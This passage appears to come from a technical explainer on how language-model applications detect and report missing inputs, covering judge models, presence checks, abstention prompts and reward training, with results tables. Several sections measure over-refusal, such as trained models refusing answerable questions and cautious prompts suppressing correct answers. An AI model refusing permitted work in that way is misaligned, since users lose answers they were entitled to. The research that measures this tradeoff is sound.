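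The hard part is listing the inputs a task needs. An upload form with three labelled slots supplies that list, but a typed request may not. "Compare the three articles" states how many there are but doesn't name them, "compare these contracts" does neither, and "does this change what we agreed?" could refer to an email, an attachment or an earlier conversation. Code that searches for phrases such as "Article 3" also raises false alarms, for instance when a user asks whether a policy complies with Article 3 of a treaty. A language model could write the list instead and would handle vague wording better, but its list may be wrong.

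Even with a perfect list, the code only checks that some text arrived under each name. It would accept the wrong contract, or a manual that had lost its footer during extraction. If the application itself shortens a document to fit a length limit, though, it can mark where it made the cut.

### Asking about one item at a time

A model can do the matching when code can't, but the question needs to specify what to look for, which "Is anything missing?" doesn't do. A presence check is a closed question about one named item, such as "Does the input include the text of Article 3, yes or no?"

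The best evidence for this difference comes from medicine, where software drafts a note from a recorded consultation and a second model, called a judge, compares the note with the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each with one complete note and one containing a single error. They removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered a statement in the other 202. The main results use 495 of these pairs and 112 complete notes.

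The study tested eight judges that differed in whether they checked accuracy alone or completeness as well, whether they gave a verdict or a score, and whether they ran once or eight times. Each judge's result was the share of pairs in which it rated the flawed note worse, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.50. The results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

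In practice a judge gets one note, with no complete version to compare it with. Judges that gave a verdict on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete ones. Running a judge eight times made little difference. Explicitly instructing one judge to report omissions raised its detection rate from 13% to 26%, while the share of complete notes it flagged stayed at 12%. An automatic search for better prompts produced gains that disappeared on consultations the researchers had held back for a final test.

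Detection improved when Fox and colleagues broke the task into presence checks:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second call removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. For each remaining fact, a model answers whether the note contains it.
4. Code flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The second method combines listing and checking in one prompt and lets the model reason. It flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10.

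| | Separate calls | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost of one run | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| Content of a flag | The missing fact and its severity | A score |

The single-call rates come from a majority vote over three runs. The lead in detection is too large to attribute to chance, but the false-alarm rates are based on 3 and 7 notes out of 112 and might not really differ. Both methods still miss most omissions.

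The list of facts explains only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of pairs, giving a judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its result on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking a separate question about each fact raised it to 0.79. How the code uses the answers also matters. With about 38 facts per note, one missing fact lowers the average by less than three percentage points, so a threshold on the average caught only 7.6% of notes with omissions. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same answers and the same false-alarm rate.

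When the note restated the missing fact elsewhere, the separate calls caught none of the 57 omissions and the single call caught 4. A presence check for Article 3 could fail in a similar way, because the request mentions Article 3 and another article may quote it. Asking the model to copy Article 3's first sentence would be safer. Code could then confirm that the sentence is in the input and isn't part of another article.

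The false-alarm rates also rose sharply on notes from three commercial products. The separate calls flagged 22% of the notes in which an earlier audit had confirmed no error, and the single call flagged 44%. Some of those notes may contain omissions that the audit missed, so the true rates could be lower. With a new threshold, the single call detected 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

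The contact author lists an address at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and the researchers themselves designed the method that uses separate calls. The physician who reviewed some of the results is a co-author. The researchers have released the constructed notes, the prompts and the judges' answers, so others can check most of the work.

Missing articles should be easier to find than missing facts, because users often name the articles and there are fewer of them to check. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting an absence, and errors are independent, three checks will raise a false alarm on about 3% of complete requests, while 38 checks will do so on about 32%. Presence checks help detect gaps, but they fix reporting only if code acts on the answers, since a model that has answered "no" when asked whether Article 3 is present could still invent it in the comparison.

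### Instructions to admit gaps

An instruction is easy to add and mainly helps with reporting the gap. Mohammadi used one sentence telling models to stay within the material and state any gaps, which nearly eliminated unsupported claims about parts the material didn't cover. Claude Haiku 4.5 still answered every covered part, but Llama 3.1 8B failed to answer 7% of them, compared with 1% without the instruction.

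The remaining errors were subtler. For example, a model might answer flatly that bots aren't allowed when the material says that many job sites prohibit them. Haiku, acting as judge, found such additions in 2% of Haiku's covered parts and 8% of Llama's. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers, respectively.

Stricter prompts can suppress correct answers. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted made-up facts into long texts condensed from Balzac's novels and asked four models about them. Some answers were stated in the text, some required inference, and some weren't there. The standard prompt allowed clear inferences. The cautious prompt added a set reply for the models to give when information was missing, banned assumptions, and ended with "Don't make it up." The table shows the percentage of correct answers with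 the standard prompt, then with the cautious one.

| Model | Stated facts | Inferences | Absent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 74.1 → 89.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 | 83.2 → 82.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 86.7 → 91.2 |

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili conclude that such prompts impose a "safety tax" on correct answers, especially those that need inference. Their table supports this for only one model. GPT-5 mini gave fewer correct answers, and at its maximum length of 272,000 tokens its score fell from 88% to 68% on inferences and from 89% to 72% on stated facts. DeepSeek V3.2 became more honest about absent facts and lost almost no correct answers. Developers therefore have to measure the loss for the model they use. Banning "any assumption" may also be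 stricter than necessary in a prompt that asks for inferences, though the researchers didn't test a milder version.

Telling a model to abstain when material is insufficient doesn't help if the material is wrong. For *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan edited passages to support a false answer, for example by replacing the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer. Three small models told to abstain when material was insufficient answered at most 1% of questions when the passages lacked the answer, but an average of 41.6% when one passage had been altered. An application that loads the wrong contract creates a similar problem, because that contract may well have a termination clause.

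With the instruction, the models also answered fewer of the answerable questions, 79.3% instead of 91.7%. Just under half of the answers they stopped giving had been correct. Setiawan then had the models compare each answer with what they had learned in training and abstain if the two conflicted. They answered only 13.3% of the misleading questions, but also only 33.4% of the answerable ones.

Partly relevant material also makes models less cautious. In *CLADE*, a page that didn't mention the answer raised abstention by 28.5 percentage points compared with no page, while a page that gave only a broad category for the answer raised it by 14.7 points. A model given two articles out of three also has partial material, so an instruction may work less well there than when everything relevant is missing.

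### A separate judgement of whether the material is enough

One model can also judge whether the material is sufficient before a second model's answer reaches the user. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines material as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. This check doesn't require the correct answer, so an application can use it on new questions.

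Gemini 1.5 Pro was given this definition and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, which is consistent with a true accuracy of about 87% to 96%. Without the example, agreement was 87%.

Refusing every question with insufficient material would discard many good answers, because the leading models still got 35% to 62% of those questions right. Some they could answer from training, and others were yes-or-no questions that they could guess. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the label with the model's confidence in its own answer:

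probability of a wrong answer = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a + b × confidence + c × sufficient)))

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to past answers. The application withholds an answer if this probability is above a chosen limit. Compared with using confidence alone, the share of correct answers among those given rose by at most 2% to 10%, depending on the model. Gemma 27B showed no gain on one hard set of questions.

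When a whole article is missing, the reason for not refusing outright mostly no longer applies, because the model is unlikely to have learned the article's contents in training or to guess them correctly. The application can then act on the label alone and ask for the article, which addresses both detection and reporting.

However, the method needs some changes for tasks that compare articles. To save money, the researchers also used a smaller judge that read the material in 1,600-token pieces and labeled all of it sufficient if any one piece was. No single piece would contain three full-length articles, so this judge could reject a request that included all three. Judging each article separately would be better.

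Checking the finished answer is a poor way to detect a missing input. RAGAS, a widely used tool, measures how much of an answer the source material supports. When Mohammadi ran it on 20 responses, it marked down all of them, including five with no unsupported claims. It counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported, although that is the right reply when information is missing.

### Room for an honest answer in a form

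An escape value gives a model a place to report a gap it has detected. In PhantomFill, GPT-5.5 used one whenever the form included it, but small models rarely did when software forced them to follow the form.

Setiawan's small models also had to fill in a form, but they abstained far more often than Usman's. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In Setiawan's study, these two models abstained at least 96% of the time when the passages lacked the answer, even without an instruction about abstaining. Setiawan's form starts with a field for choosing "answer" or "abstain", whereas Usman's had an escape value in each field. Putting that choice first may help because the model makes it before writing any content.

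The likes on Usman's posts or Setiawan's instruction to use only the passages could also explain the result. Testing both forms on the same inputs would show which difference matters. A separate field is useful either way, because a dashboard can exclude every record marked "abstain".

### Training that rewards flagging

Developers can also change what training rewards. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models questions with missing information, then checked separately whether the reasoning mentioned the gap and whether the final answer abstained.

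The training makes a model write a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable" before it tries to solve the problem, and stop if the verdict is "unanswerable". The main reward is 1 for a correct answer to a complete question or for abstaining on an incomplete one, and −1 for abstaining on a complete one. For comparison, models without this training were told to check for missing information first and otherwise answer briefly.

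| Model and method | Detected the gap | Abstained | Refused complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 14B, unchanged | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0% |
| With the instruction | 56.5% | 52.7% | 0.4% |
| With training | 88.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, unchanged | 52.9% | 21.1% | 0% |
| With the instruction | 72.8% | 65.8% | 1.2% |
| With training | 72.9% | 72.4% | 5.3% |

The unchanged models detected many gaps that they didn't report, and the instruction alone removed most of this difference between detection and reporting. Training improved detection for DeepSeek. For Qwen, it improved only reporting compared with the instruction. Detection and abstention matched almost perfectly after training, partly because a model that writes "unanswerable" has to stop.

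Training also produced more false alarms than the instruction did. If 50 of 1,000 requests were incomplete, then at DeepSeek's rates the model would report 26 gaps and raise 4 false alarms with the instruction. With training, it would report 44 gaps and raise 72 false alarms, which is about four extra false alarms for each extra gap reported.

A bare refusal doesn't tell the user what to send. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to name the missing information. On an unanswerable question, the model earned 0.3 points for replying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. It lost a point for replying "I don't know" to an answerable question.

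After training, the model refused 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly named the problem in 55.1% of all unanswerable questions, up from 0.6%. It refused 20.4% of answerable questions, up from 18.8%. Without the penalty, it refused 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones.

Before training, the model refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, so a question it refused was less likely to have a gap than one it answered. Some of the improvement after training could come from learning the required reply format. Showing the untrained model five worked examples, one of them unanswerable, raised correct refusals to 59.2% and false ones to 23.2%.

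Other researchers have adjusted the reward in different ways. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) gives the highest reward for asking about the missing information, a lower one for an answer that depends on it, such as a dose per kilogram when the patient's weight is missing, and the lowest for abstaining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a larger reward for refusing questions they are unlikely to get right. If an agent refuses too often, the reward falls and can become a penalty.

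Training on one kind of gap may not carry over fully to another. Liang and colleagues used reward-based training on maths problems with missing or faulty conditions. On two tests they hadn't used for training, refusals of unanswerable questions rose by only about ten percentage points, from 30.0% to 40.1% and from 82.3% to 91.4%. Their training may also do less for a request with a missing attachment.
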